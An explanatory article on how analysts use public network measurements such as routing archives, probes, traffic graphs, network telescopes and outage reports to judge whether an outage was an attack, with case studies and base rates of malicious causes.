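# Judging from public data whether an infrastructure outage was an attack

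## What it means to blame an outage on an attack

An outage is a period when a service or network is unavailable or badly degraded for its users. Hardware failures, software bugs, mistyped commands, storms and hostile action can all cause one. Hostile action means deliberate damage or disruption by an outside party, whether by cutting a cable, firing a missile or running malicious code. Governments sometimes order the networks in their own country offline, as Iran's did in January 2026. These shutdowns are also deliberate, but they belong in a separate category.

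Outsiders can watch many outages as they happen through public telemetry, which is any measurement of networks and services that anyone can consult, such as routing records, traffic graphs and counts of user complaints. RIPE Atlas, a network of small devices that volunteers run around the world, produces 1.3 billion measurement results a day, according to *Day in the Life of RIPE Atlas* (2025). IODA (Internet Outage Detection and Analysis), as described in *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (2026), combines three signals in near real time: whether a network's addresses appear in the global routing system, whether they answer test messages, and how much stray background traffic comes from them.

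Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is analysis that uses only publicly available information. When analysts use it to judge who or what caused an incident, that judgement is called an attribution. Many people make such judgements quickly. In *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, Walker (2026) reported that much of the internet blamed AI agents for a run of American outages in November 2026, though experts saw no sign of hacking.

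### How a website reaches its user, and where that can break

Suppose someone opens a shop's website. The browser has the shop's name but needs its numerical address, which it gets from the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. If the directory has no entry for the shop, the website is unreachable even though its servers are working.

That happened by accident to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud company, in October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to two copies of a program that updates DNS records for a database service in northern Virginia. One copy checked that its plan for the records was current, then stalled. By the time it wrote the plan, the check was out of date, so it overwrote a newer plan with an old one. The other copy, which was clearing away old plans at the time, then deleted this one, removing every address for the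 database.

DNS can also fail because someone attacks it. In 2016 the Mirai botnet, a large group of hijacked household devices, attacked the DNS operator Dyn with a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many machines send so much traffic that real users can't get through. Some attackers enlarge the flood by sending small queries to badly run public servers with the victim's address forged as the return address, so the much larger replies go to the victim. *Border Gateway Protocol Security and Resilience* (Sriram and Montgomery, 2025) puts the resulting volumes in the hundreds of gigabits per second. The source addresses the victim sees don't identify the attacker, because the servers sending the replies belong to bystanders. The Mirai devices also belonged to bystanders, though they used their own genuine addresses.

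Once the browser has an address, its request has to cross several networks. The internet consists of tens of thousands of these networks, called autonomous systems (ASes), each run by one operator and identified by its own number. Some connect homes and offices, some carry traffic between other networks and some host content, though *Detecting Anomalous Topology, Routing Policies, and Congested Interconnections at Internet Scale* (2026) notes that most internet providers do several of these jobs. Each network uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach. The original design of BGP included no way to check that a network had the right to make an announcement.

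This can lead to route hijacks and route leaks. In a route hijack, a network announces addresses that belong to another network. Routers follow the most specific entry they hold, so a network that announces a small slice of another's address block will draw traffic for that slice from most of the world. In a route leak, a network passes on a genuine announcement to neighbours that should not have received it. Typically, a small network buys connections from two large providers and announces to one the routes it learned from the other. Traffic between the two providers can then flow through the small network, which often can't handle the load. A leak by the Nigerian provider MainOne in November 2018 took Google's services down for over an hour.

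Sriram and Montgomery's definition of a hijack covers a network that announces the addresses "accidentally or maliciously". Although the word unfortunately sounds like a crime, an analyst who reports a hijack is describing a technical event without yet saying anything about motive. Leaks can also be malicious, but Sriram, Montgomery and colleagues (2016) found in *Problem Definition and Classification of BGP Route Leaks* that they most often come from misconfiguration.

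The request from Lisbon may never reach the shop's own servers. Many sites sit behind a content delivery network (CDN), a company's worldwide set of servers that delivers and protects other organisations' websites. At Cloudflare, one of the largest CDNs, a central program applies the shop's security rules to the request, then another program finds a stored copy of the page or fetches a fresh one. Thousands of unrelated sites share these programs, so they can fail together. On 18 November 2025, as Cloudflare (2025) explained, a change to database permissions more than doubled the number of rows in a file used to detect bots. The program that read the file had a limit of 200 entries, against about 60 in normal use. The file exceeded the limit, the program crashed, and visitors to sites around the world got error pages, which a large enough DDoS can also cause.

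If the CDN has no copy, it forwards the request to the shop's software, which often runs in a cloud region. A region is a group of data centres in one area, divided into zones that are supposed to fail independently. The AWS fault of October 2025 affected one region, and Iranian drones struck two others, in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, in March 2026. Six months after the strikes, Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that the Bahrain region was effectively offline and that AWS could not recover the data held only in one of the three Emirati zones.

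All of this depends on cables and electric power, which can fail by accident or through an attack. Anchors, earthquakes and saboteurs can all break undersea cables. *Towards an Agentic Workflow for Internet Measurement Research* (2025) cites press reports of a 2022 cut in the AAE-1 cable, which caused outages from Europe to South Asia, and a fault the same year in the Falcon cable, believed to come from an air strike. The cause of a cable fault may remain uncertain even after a bombing. Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply on 28 April 2025. The investigators' final report, published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, found many interacting causes, including oscillations, poor voltage control and generators that disconnected. An attacker could also black out a country by destroying substations or opening their circuit breakers remotely.

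Because the layers depend on each other, a failure is hard to diagnose from outside. AWS had restored its DNS records by 2:25 a.m., but by then the system that starts new servers had built up such a large backlog that it stopped working, and equipment that spreads traffic between servers then began to fail too. The disruption ended at 2:20 p.m. Anyone who started looking at noon would have found many faults but no trace of the DNS fault that caused them.

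### Five claims about one outage

"It was an attack" runs together several claims that need different evidence. Take an invented case. At nine on a Monday morning, customers of a bank in a small coastal country find that they cannot use its website. In the following weeks people make five claims about it:

1. The bank's website failed.
2. It failed because a foreign network announced the bank's addresses as its own.
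3. Someone did this deliberately.
4. A certain criminal group did it.
5. A neighbouring state is responsible.

Complaints from users and timed-out probes in several countries establish that the website failed, but they would look much the same if a DNS record had disappeared or a data centre had lost power. To say how it failed, an analyst needs routing archives. These show that a network abroad began announcing some of the bank's addresses at 8:58, which fits both the time of the outage and the addresses affected.

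The routing archives do not record motive, though. Sriram and colleagues noted in 2016 that networks accidentally leaked internal routes several times a week, with hundreds or thousands of address blocks in each incident. An engineer rearranging the foreign network could have left the same record by mistake. If investigators then found that a server in that network was displaying a copy of the bank's login page and storing the passwords customers typed, they would have good evidence of intent, because nobody sets up such a server by accident. That evidence would come from the server's contents, which routing archives do not include.

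In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, the cyber policy scholar Herbert Lin says the first step in attribution is to decide whether errant behaviour is malicious or accidental, before asking who is behind it. He adds that investigators can often presume malice without a suspect, because some behaviour is so unlikely to arise by accident.

It is harder to determine who did it. The foreign router's login records contain the name of one of its engineers. She denies everything and may be telling the truth, since a thief could have used her password. Lin distinguishes the machine that did the damage from the person at the keyboard, and argues that technical traces alone cannot identify that person. Even a fingerprint or a distinctive typing rhythm can identify someone only if there is a database to compare it with. So investigators turn to other evidence, including earlier thefts that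 used the same false login page, messages on a criminals' forum, and payments. Suppose this evidence leads to a known group.

The last claim is about whom the group was working for. Lin gives the example of a hacker who is in Greece, holds Chinese citizenship and belongs to a Russian crime gang whose boss dines with a Russian intelligence officer. There is a plausible case against Greece, China, Russia or the gang, and more network data would not decide between them, though evidence of orders or payment might. Finlay and Payne point out in *The Attribution Problem and Cyber Armed Attacks* that a state bears responsibility only if the unlawful act can be attributed to it under the law. Lin thinks the answer ultimately depends on policy and political judgement as well as on facts.

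Doubts multiply along the way. Suppose the analyst is 95% sure of the hijack. Given a hijack, she thinks it 60% likely to be deliberate; given that, 50% likely to be this group's work; and given that, 40% likely that the neighbour directed the group. The probability that the neighbour attacked the bank through this group is 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4, or about 11%. None of the steps looks reckless, and the conclusion is still probably false. (The neighbour might have used somebody else, so the chance that it was involved at all is a little higher.)

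Investigators need not establish the claims in this order. When drones hit a data centre, it is clear almost immediately that the strike was deliberate. In 2013 the security company Mandiant, whose investigation Lin retells, tied a long espionage campaign to a particular unit of the Chinese army with high confidence while it remained unsure of the individual hackers' real names. Mandiant still used different evidence for each claim. Internet addresses and keyboard settings pointed to machines and to Chinese operators, and registration records and email accounts pointed to personas. To identify the army unit, Mandiant relied on location, recruitment and a match between the victims' industries and China's economic plans. It conceded that some other well-funded Chinese group very near the unit could in principle have carried out the campaign.

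### Two ways of being wrong

An analyst can call a fault an attack, or call an attack a fault.

A false report of an attack can start a dispute between states. *Non-Escalatory Attribution of International Cyber Incidents* (2023), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), recommends measures to keep reactions to an incident from escalating, including better technical capacity to investigate. Traders react faster than diplomats. They can sell shares in a supposedly breached company within minutes, and a correction the next day does not reverse their losses.

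Wrongly suspecting an attack can also delay the repair. Cloudflare's engineers suspected one in November 2025 even though they had all their internal logs. The database query behind the bad file ran every five minutes, and at first only some of the machines that ran it produced the faulty version. So the network failed, recovered and failed again, which is very unusual for an internal error. Cloudflare's status page, which runs entirely outside its own infrastructure, went down at the same time by coincidence. There had also been a recent series of huge DDoS attacks from a botnet called Aisuru. Some of the team concluded that an attacker might be targeting both the network and the status page. The engineers stopped the bad file at 14:24, about three hours after the first errors. Cloudflare does not separate the time lost to the wrong theory from the time that any diagnosis would have taken,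 so outsiders cannot tell how much the wrong theory delayed the repair.

The opposite mistake lets the attacker continue. If the bank mistakes its hijack for a typing error, it will not reset the stolen passwords, and the group can come back the following week. According to Lin, victims who cannot say who or what is responsible struggle to stop the harm and cannot punish anyone, so they can hardly deter the next attempt. Finlay and Payne similarly say that states often cannot respond to a threat in practice unless they know where it comes from.

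How certain someone needs to be depends on what they want to do. The bank's providers can filter out the false route as soon as they know it is false, whatever the motive. Resetting passwords makes sense once theft is a serious possibility. An arrest requires identifying a person, and sanctions against the neighbour require establishing the whole chain. An operator who suspects an attack and drops the idea after an hour has lost only that hour, but a minister who accuses another government on the same evidence may not be able to take the accusation back.

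### The measurements come first

Outside observers often know that something has failed before its operator explains anything. ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company, reports in *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) that a significant share of the Cloudflare-dependent services it watched were returning errors within minutes of the start of the outage. The error code indicated a failure inside servers rather than a broken connection, but observers could not tell from it whether the cause was a bad file or an attack.

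The public usually can't learn what caused an outage until the operator publishes its account, called a post-mortem. Cloudflare published one on the day of its outage, which is exceptionally fast, and AWS published one within the week. AWS has committed to publishing a summary after any failure that affects customers broadly and significantly. Post-mortems contain information that outsiders can't measure. In October 2025, anyone could see that the database's name no longer led to an address, but only AWS could see that two of its own programs had conflicted.

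Power grid outages take longer to explain. The Iberian blackout unfolded in roughly 90 seconds, according to the trade site Digital Substation. ENTSO-E's *28 April blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025) announced the factual report, which came out on 3 October, five months after the blackout. The 472-page final report, which gave the causes, followed on 20 March 2026.

Governments can take months to name an attacker, and often they never do. In one of the successful cases, the United States publicly blamed Russian state-sponsored hackers on 10 May 2022 for attacks on satellite communications networks (Kuehn, 2023). The best-known of those attacks had happened eleven weeks earlier, on 24 February. *Whodunit in Cyberspace* (Kuehn, 2023, ORF America *Background Paper No. 18*) describes malicious incidents as ubiquitous and public attributions as "few and far between", partly because governments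 weigh their own interests before they speak.

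## What public measurements show and what they leave out

Until an operator explains an outage, outsiders have to infer it from a few indirect public measurements. For example, routing archives store routing announcements, and complaint sites count complaints. Both can change for reasons other than an outage, which can mislead an analyst.

### Routing archives

The public projects RouteViews and RIPE RIS run BGP collectors. These machines connect to the routers of cooperating networks and store every routing message those routers send. IODA uses data from about 500 of these routers, according to *Internet Outage Detection and Analysis (IODA)*, a page from CAIDA, the San Diego research group that first ran the system.

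IODA uses the archives to look for outages. Every five minutes, it rebuilds the global routing table and counts the blocks of 256 addresses in each country and network that at least half of the contributing routers list. *IODA* (2024), from APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, explains that a fall in this count suggests that networks have dropped off the internet.

A route announcement only advertises a path, and traffic sent along it may not arrive. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* found that 80% to 88% of the country's address blocks stayed in the global routing table during its two shutdowns of 2026. That is the normal level, because Iranian networks never announce the rest. The company that runs Iran's international gateway left the routes up and discarded the traffic. The 2019 shutdown included some route withdrawals, which lowered the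 announced share from 85% to as low as 55%. A routing monitor that detected that drop would have missed both shutdowns in 2026.

The archives also contain activity created by the collection process itself. CAIDA illustrates how, when the connection between a collector and a router resets, the collector misses whatever the router sends during the gap, then records extra messages as the router sends its table again. Someone who only counts messages will mistake these extra messages for a disturbance on the wider internet.

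### The burst of announcements at Optus

At 4:04 a.m. Sydney time on 8 November 2023, traffic to and from Optus, one of Australia's largest telecoms companies, fell almost to zero. More than 10 million people lost phone and internet service. Cloudflare Radar, a public site for traffic and routing statistics, showed a burst of BGP announcements about Optus's addresses at the same moment, and people began sharing the graph on social media. ITPro's *Optus network outage evokes memories of infamous 2021 Facebook crash* suggested that the spike could have caused the outage. On a mailing list for Australian network engineers, one member noticed that Cloudflare was also reporting hijack warnings but was unsure whether they were related. Hawker (2023), in *Optus downtime chat + affecting SMS verification to Telstra?*, replied that BGP seemed to have broken.

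The outage caused the burst of BGP messages, which routers send only when something changes. When Optus withdrew a route, each router that had been using it looked for a replacement among the paths its other neighbours had offered earlier. Those paths also ended at Optus and no longer worked, but the withdrawals had not yet reached every router. The router picked one of these paths, announced it to its neighbours, then received notice that it had been withdrawn and tried the next. This process, called path hunting, typically produces about ten times as many announcements as withdrawals, according to Madory in *Digging into the Optus Outage*, an analysis for the network monitoring company Kentik. One large block of Optus addresses took more than 20 minutes to disappear from all the routing tables.

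The withdrawals did not explain the outage either, because Optus was still announcing about 40% of its usual address space, and traffic to those addresses also fell by more than 90%. Madory concluded that something inside Optus had stopped the network from carrying traffic. Optus later said that after a routine software upgrade, a flood of routing information from another network exceeded the safety limits on key routers, causing them to disconnect themselves. The public data were enough to place the failure inside Optus, but they would have looked the same if an intruder had shut the routers down.

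Path hunting also causes false alarms about route leaks. Radar reports a leak if even one message contains a path that breaks the usual rules between customers and providers, and routers briefly try many such paths while they hunt. APNIC's *Ephemeral leaks and automated BGP route leak detection* (2026) traces one alert, from 31 March 2026, back to the raw messages. At the vantage point examined, the leaked path appeared twice and lasted less than a second each time. A second leak lasted a little over two seconds, and a third, which an older detector reported, lasted almost a minute. The article argues that many of Radar's reported leaks, perhaps most, are of this kind, including one that a security blogger had linked to events in Venezuela in January 2026. A better rule would also consider how long a bad path lasted and how far it spread.

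As in the bank's case, a false announcement that persists and matches the outage in time and place can show how the service failed, but not whether anyone intended it.

### Active probing

Another way to check whether a network works is to send it a message and wait for a reply. RIPE Atlas users can have up to 1,024 volunteer-run probes do this and can set an alert on the results. By default, RIPE Atlas issues a general alert if even one probe loses more than 75% of its packets. One volunteer's bad home connection can therefore trigger the alert, unless the user has allowed more probes to fail.

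IODA sends test messages to a large share of the internet's addresses in ten-minute rounds and records which address blocks answer. Baltra and Heidemann (2019), in *Improving the Optics of Active Outage Detection (extended)*, note that such methods are accurate for most of the internet but not for sparsely occupied blocks, where few addresses answer. Mobile phones typically don't answer at all. On 8 February 2024, the day of Pakistan's election, the interior ministry ordered mobile networks to shut down. IODA's automatic detection missed the shutdown because the probing signal barely changed and the software of the time did not recognise the falls in other signals as unusual.

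A lack of replies can also mean that a firewall is discarding the probes, and a reply can be fake. After each of Iran's shutdowns in 2026, the number of Iranian machines visible to Censys, a company that scans the whole internet, rose to about 3.6 times its level before January. Around three million of these machines did not exist; *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* found that equipment at the international gateway was generating their replies, even for addresses that no machine can hold. Censys also keeps unresponsive machines on its list for up to 72 hours, so anyone relying on its raw count would have dated the March shutdown a day or two late.

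IODA guards against errors like these by comparing routing and probing data with stray traffic, which infected or misconfigured machines constantly send to unused addresses. *Chocolatine* (2019) explains that IODA first filters out stray traffic that seems to have forged source addresses, because it would distort estimates of where the traffic came from. When several signals drop at the same time, IODA multiplies their scores. A high combined score makes it more likely that the outage is real, but doesn't indicate whether anyone caused it on purpose.

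Probing by itself supports the claim that a network failed. Adding routing data can help locate the failure and gives a rough idea of how it happened. When Cyclone Judy struck Vanuatu in March 2023, many addresses stopped answering but the country's routes stayed up, which suggests that the operators' core networks had survived and their customers had lost power or connections. Two days later Cyclone Kevin took down some of the routes as well. The analysts knew about both storms from other sources. APNIC states that IODA alone cannot determine the cause of an outage, and *Unlocking Connectivity Insights*, from IODA, tells users to treat IODA's alerts only as a starting point.

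### Traffic volumes

Cloudflare serves so many websites that it can detect when a country's internet traffic drops, and it has published the rule its Radar service uses to do this. Radar takes a country's last 24 hours of traffic, finds the six most similar stretches in the previous 28 days, and uses their median to forecast the next hour in four 15-minute blocks. It ignores any shortfall smaller than 10% of the usual difference between quiet and busy times. For a larger shortfall to count as an anomaly, either all four blocks must fall short of the forecast by a set percentage or the latest block must fall short by a higher one. Cloudflare gives 40% and 60% as examples. With those values and a forecast of 100 units per block, traffic of 55 in all four blocks would count as an anomaly, as would 35 in the latest block alone, but 50 in a single block would not.

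Cloudflare staff then look for the same drop in other data and either verify the anomaly or delete it as a false positive. Cloudflare chose to miss some outages rather than publish false ones, and it left out networks with fewer than 1% of a country's users. National totals can also hide local disruptions. In Iran, many customers share each public address, which makes it hard for IODA or Cloudflare to detect jamming or throttling in one part of the country, according to *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026). The absence of an alert is therefore weak evidence that there was no disruption. Alerts can also come late. During a Verizon outage in the United States in September 2024, users reported that their phones weren't working before Cloudflare saw a noticeable change in requests, according to its *Impact of Verizon’s September 30 outage on Internet traffic* (2024).

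Some kinds of traffic rise when a service fails. On 5 May 2026 the registry for Germany's .de addresses began issuing invalid cryptographic signatures, and DNS servers that check signatures rejected every .de name. Queries for .de names rose worldwide because the servers could not store the failed answers and had to look the names up again each time. Someone who saw only the query graph might have suspected a flood attack.

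Two outages in Tanzania show that a fall in traffic volume doesn't reveal its cause. On 29 October 2025, during violent protests over the presidential election, traffic from the country fell by more than 90% compared with the week before. It came back for about two hours the next day, then collapsed again until 3 November. Cloudflare's *Cable cuts, storms, and DNS* (2026) lists the event as a government-directed shutdown and reports that Tanzanian networks kept announcing nearly all their addresses. On 27 June 2026, a power failure caused another sharp drop that lasted at least five hours. Cloudflare's *Natural disasters and government interference* (Ohlsen, 2026) calls the telemetry from the two events "nearly identical".

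The October shutdown lasted much longer, but nobody watching the first few hours of either event could have known how long it would go on. People could tell the two apart because of the election, the protests and the reports of a power failure, none of which appear in a traffic graph. Neither event was an attack by an outsider, but if a government order and a power failure produce almost the same graph, there is little reason to expect sabotage of the power supply to look different.

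Timing can sometimes point to intent. Sudan's internet went down ten times between 13 and 23 April 2026, each time from about 11:45 to 15:15 UTC. Accidental outages don't follow such a regular schedule. But Ohlsen could explain the pattern only because the hours matched those of national exams, during which the government cuts access to prevent cheating.

A coincidence with a single event is much weaker evidence. On 7 December 2025, hours after an attempted coup in Benin, traffic from the country fell by as much as 80% for an hour. The three networks affected all bought connections from the same international provider, so a fault there could have hit them together, and Cloudflare did not conclude what caused the drop. Traffic volumes alone can show only that something failed. The *Pulse Shutdown Tracker Methodology* of the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation, requires staff to verify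 that a disruption was intentional before they list it as a shutdown, using reputable news reports, official orders to providers or accounts from people the organisation trusts.

### Network telescopes

A network telescope is a large block of unused addresses whose owner records all traffic sent to them. It supplies IODA's stray-traffic signal and can also reveal some DDoS attacks while they are happening.

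Suppose an attacker floods a server with connection requests, each with a different, randomly forged return address. The server replies to all of these addresses, which are spread across the whole internet, so a predictable share of the replies reaches the telescope, where no genuine reply should ever arrive. The telescope at the University of California, San Diego, covers about 12 million of the 4.3 billion or so addresses in the older and still common version of the internet's addressing system, or one in 358.

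The usual rule counts an attack when at least 25 such packets arrive from one victim over at least 60 seconds. On average, a victim must send about 9,000 replies for the San Diego telescope to receive 25, and about 215,000 for ORION, a telescope with half a million addresses. *The Age of DDoScovery* (Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2024) puts the smallest attacks that the two can detect in five minutes at 0.026 and 0.60 megabits per second, both tiny compared with modern floods. The smallest telescope in *A Multi-Cloud View of Internet Background Radiation* (2026) has only 336 addresses, so a victim would have to send some 320 million replies to meet the same rule. That study rejects a single set of thresholds for telescopes of such different sizes.

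Telescopes are the only instrument here that can provide direct evidence of intent, because a software bug or a power cut is unlikely to make machines contact a server from thousands of random false addresses. But evidence of an attack does not show that the attack took the server down. Many servers withstand floods, and a server may fail for another reason during a small flood. The forged addresses also hide the sender, so a telescope cannot help with the fourth and fifth claims.

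Telescopes miss many attacks. When attackers bounce a flood off public servers, all the replies go to the victim, and botnets such as Mirai don't forge addresses. Researchers catch some of the bounced attacks with honeypots, decoy machines that pretend to be badly run servers. Hopscotch, a honeypot system with 65 addresses, counts an attack after five packets, while AmpPot, which answers from about 30 addresses, waits for 100 packets. Honeypots can mistake a scan for an attack. Companies that filter DDoS traffic have the best view because the floods pass through their equipment, but they rarely share the data.

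Even instruments of the same kind can give different results. Hiesgen and colleagues compared ten sets of attack data from 2019 to 2023 and found that the two telescopes recorded short peaks at different times. ORION's largest peak was in the first half of 2022, and San Diego's was in the second quarter of 2023. ORION's smaller size could explain part of the difference. Some attacks may also be too short to use addresses from the whole internet, and some attackers may avoid known telescopes. The researchers add that they generally cannot tell from their data whether attacks were absent or measurements were missing, so an analyst who finds no sign of a flood in telescope data cannot rule one out.

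### Complaints, status pages and attack maps

The first figures in news reports often come from Downdetector, a website where people report that a service isn't working. It covers more than 14,000 services and also collects signs of trouble from social media, according to GSMA, the mobile operators' association. The company told News Center Maine that it declares an incident when reports are "significantly higher than the typical volume for that time of day", but it does not say how much higher. An unofficial copy of its help page, *How does Downdetector determine if there’s an incident?*, says the site averages reports for that time of day over the previous year and counts only one report per person for each company.

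People reporting an outage often blame the wrong company. When Verizon's mobile network failed across the United States on 14 January 2026, reports about it peaked at nearly 200,000. Reports about its rivals AT&T and T-Mobile, and about Google and AWS, rose at the same time. Android Authority's *T-Mobile and AT&T also seeing an uptick in outage reports* (2026) suggests that customers of the other carriers had tried to call Verizon phones and blamed their own network. AT&T and T-Mobile each had fewer than 2,000 reports, which was about 1% of Verizon's figure but about a hundred times their normal level of fewer than 20.

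Because Downdetector compares each service with its own past, a failure at one company can look like simultaneous failures at half a dozen, and so like a coordinated attack. Comparing the raw numbers of reports across companies corrects for this. Verizon blamed "a software issue" for its outage (Michigan Public, 2026).

Some reported outages never happened. In December 2025, after players in the United States had trouble reaching Fortnite and other games, Downdetector received many reports about AWS. AWS replied that the claims were false and its services were running normally (Agarwal, 2025, *AWS denies global outage report, says services functioning normally*). Vodafone (2020) complained that British media had reported three network failures that spring when its network was working perfectly. Operators have an interest in denying outages, so the best check is whether routing, probing or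 traffic data changed at the same time. Downdetector can also fail along with the services it covers. It ran badly during the Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025, according to a notice copied by IsDown, a site that collects status pages. User complaints can show that many people had trouble, and usually which company was at the centre of it.

Many operators' status pages are not updated automatically. ThousandEyes says that minutes or even hours can pass before an outage appears on one, and that companies often revise the start time in later reports. Microsoft dated the start of an outage in its Azure cloud on 29 October 2025 to 15:41 UTC, about 45 minutes after Cloudflare saw failed connections begin to climb. When Vodafone's British network went down six days earlier, its status checker went down too. A status page that shows no problems is therefore weak evidence that the service is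 working. If the operator announces a cause on the page, the analyst should weigh it as testimony from someone with inside knowledge and a reputation to protect.

Maps of "live attacks", with coloured arcs between countries, deserve the least trust. They do not accurately show DDoS attacks in progress, though Vice notes that people often think they do. An arc's starting point is also unreliable when attackers forge addresses or use other people's machines. On its own, such a map supports none of the five claims.

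### What each instrument can support

The table gives the most that each instrument can establish without help from the others, assuming that the analyst has avoided the errors above.

| Instrument | It failed | How it failed | Someone did it deliberately | Who did it, or for which state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGP collectors | Yes, if routes disappear | Yes, for lasting hijacks, leaks and withdrawals | No | No |
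| Active probing | Yes, except where few machines answer | Roughly, with routing data | No | No |
| Traffic volumes | Yes, for large drops | Rarely | No; a repeated schedule is a clue | No |
| Network telescopes | Sometimes, if a region's stray traffic stops | No; a flood may not be the cause | An attack, yes; that it caused the outage, no | No |
| Crowd reports | Yes, but perhaps at another company | No | No | No |
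| Status pages | Yes, often late | Only on the operator's word | Only on the operator's word | Only on the operator's word |
| Attack maps | No | No | No | No |

Most of the evidence that could fill the right-hand side of the table is inside the operator's systems or at the damaged site. Change records show what staff or customers altered just before the failure. In the Azure outage, outsiders could measure failed connections, but only Microsoft's own records could show that valid and "non-malicious" changes by customers had triggered a hidden bug. Login records and command histories show which account issued a command and from which machine. If malicious code did the damage, investigators usually have to recover it from the affected computers, and the attacker may have tried to erase it.

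Someone has to inspect the site to find an outage's physical cause. When the Dominican Republic lost power in November 2025, Cloudflare's graphs showed that the country's internet traffic had fallen by almost half. Technical investigators traced the blackout to a substation where a live line had been disconnected by hand, which caused a short circuit. In June 2026, traffic from Karib Cable, a large provider in Saint Lucia, fell to essentially zero for most of a day, reportedly because of a cut fibre. The traffic graph would have looked the same whether someone had cut the fibre accidentally or deliberately.

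## How often outages are caused by attacks

Public measurements rarely show why an outage happened, so an analyst needs to know what share of similar past outages were caused by attacks before weighing the clues about a new one. Statisticians call this share the base rate, and the past outages used to calculate it the reference class.

Nobody keeps a complete list of the world's outages and their causes. The available figures come from regulators, companies that monitor internet traffic and surveys of data centre operators, and they count different things. According to the broadest figures, attacks cause between 6% and 9% of outages. The share is much higher in a country under bombardment, and probably also among the worst failures of companies' own computer systems.

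### Telecom networks

Europe has some of the best figures, because telecoms companies there must report significant incidents to a national regulator. The regulators send summaries, including the cause, to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) covers 188 incidents from that year, of which 178 were service outages. System failures, such as broken hardware and software bugs, caused 60% of the incidents, human error 19%, natural phenomena 13%, and malicious actions 8% (15 incidents).

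Physical damage caused all 184 million user hours (the number of users multiplied by the hours they went without service) that ENISA recorded as lost to malicious actions that year. Three cases of arson caused 93 million, seven cable cuts 61 million, and three cable thefts 30 million. Someone who steals a cable to sell the copper damages the network deliberately, so the theft counts as hostile action. But people who ask whether an outage was an attack usually have hackers or a foreign state in mind, and 8% is too high for their question.

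The longer record, from 2012 to 2024, gives a rough figure for cyberattacks. Regulators reported 1,930 incidents in that period and classed 114 (6%) as malicious. About half of those were denial-of-service attacks, or roughly 3% of all incidents.

Fifteen cases are too few for a precise estimate. If the 2024 incidents were a random sample, the true malicious share could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 13%. The share may also have risen. In 2023 and 2024 together, 31 of 344 incidents were malicious, or 9%. Subtracting those years from the long record leaves 83 of 1,586 for 2012 to 2022, or 5%. Naydenov and colleagues nevertheless describe malicious actions as relatively stable. They advise caution about trends because most countries have lowered the threshold at which operators must report an incident.

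ENISA has a second count that is easy to confuse with this one. *2024 Telecommunications Cyber Threat Overview* (Boutemeur, 2025) reports 30 cybersecurity incidents in the sector in 2024, gathered from open sources. The threat groups it lists include spies, ransomware gangs and political hackers. Spies generally want the network to keep running, so some of the 30 incidents may have caused no outage. The count also excludes outages that were not caused by attacks. The 16% obtained by dividing 30 by 188 is therefore not the share of outages caused by attacks.

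### Company systems and cloud services

*Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026), published by the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, covers 122 publicly reported outages from 2025. Damage to fibre-optic cables was the leading cause, at more than double its long-term average. No cause accounted for more than about a quarter of the outages, so cyberattacks and ransomware, which form one category, caused well under half.

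The same analysis describes ten outages that received the highest severity grade. Configuration or software errors caused four, at Barclays, AWS, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare. Fires caused two, and a cooling failure caused one. The other three resulted from ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. The victims were the retailer Marks & Spencer, the carmaker Jaguar and the technology distributor Ingram Micro.

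Uptime chose these ten as examples, so three in ten is not a reliable rate. All three attacks hit companies' internal systems, while the big cloud and content delivery companies brought down their own services. The attacks also caused much longer disruptions. Marks & Spencer could not sell online for 46 days and Jaguar shut its factories for five weeks, while the AWS, Azure and Cloudflare outages each ended within a day.

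Uptime also surveys operators. Of 122 respondents who had serious network outages in the past three years, 9% named malicious cyberattacks as a common cause and 41% named configuration or change management failures. Of 74 respondents with serious outages of IT systems or software, 15% named a cyberattack or security issue. These are shares of respondents, not of outages, and each respondent could pick up to three causes. An operator that had nine software failures and one attack might name both causes or only the first. "Security issue" is also a broader term than "attack". Donnellan and colleagues note that security-related outages increasingly include misconfigurations, access control failures and disruptions that staff cause while patching.

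They rate the accuracy of public reports as "poor" and of their own surveys as "fair/good". Their list of publicly reported outages over-represents large consumer services and countries with an open press, and it includes outages whose causes nobody disclosed. It leaves out the smallest outages and most security breaches that did not stop a service completely. They consider the list useful mainly for following trends.

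### Cables, power grids and national networks

Cloudflare (2025) counted 174 major internet outages worldwide between 1 January and 2 December 2025, and the full-year total was more than 180. Almost half were government shutdowns, many of them timed to school exams.

Cloudflare has not published a full breakdown of the rest, but its quarterly reviews describe the most notable cases. Cloudflare's *Q1 2025 Internet disruption summary*, Belson's *Shutdown season*, Cloudflare's *Online outages* (2025) and the fourth-quarter review together describe about 75 disruptions that were not government shutdowns. At least seven, or 9%, were hostile:

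- Hackers destroyed the network of the Russian provider Nodex in January.
- Saboteurs cut cables in Syria in January and again in March.
- A denial-of-service attack took the Russian provider ASVT offline for about ten hours in May.
- Vandals damaged Airtel's fibre in Malawi in June.
- A cyberattack disrupted YemenNet, which the Houthi movement controls, in August.
- Russian drones knocked out power around Odesa in Ukraine in December.

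Three of the seven were cyberattacks, or 4% of the 75. All seven except the vandalism in Malawi happened in countries that were at war or had recently been.

Cable cuts are more often malicious than telecom incidents in general, at least in recent European data. Regulators classed seven (17%) of the 41 cable-cut incidents in 2024 as malicious, and none in 2023. Human error, such as a digger hitting a cable, caused 14 of the 2024 incidents. Three of Europe's 15 malicious telecom incidents that year affected submarine cables. The International Cable Protection Committee, the industry's association, estimates that there are 150 to 200 submarine cable faults a year worldwide, most of them caused by fishing gear and anchors.

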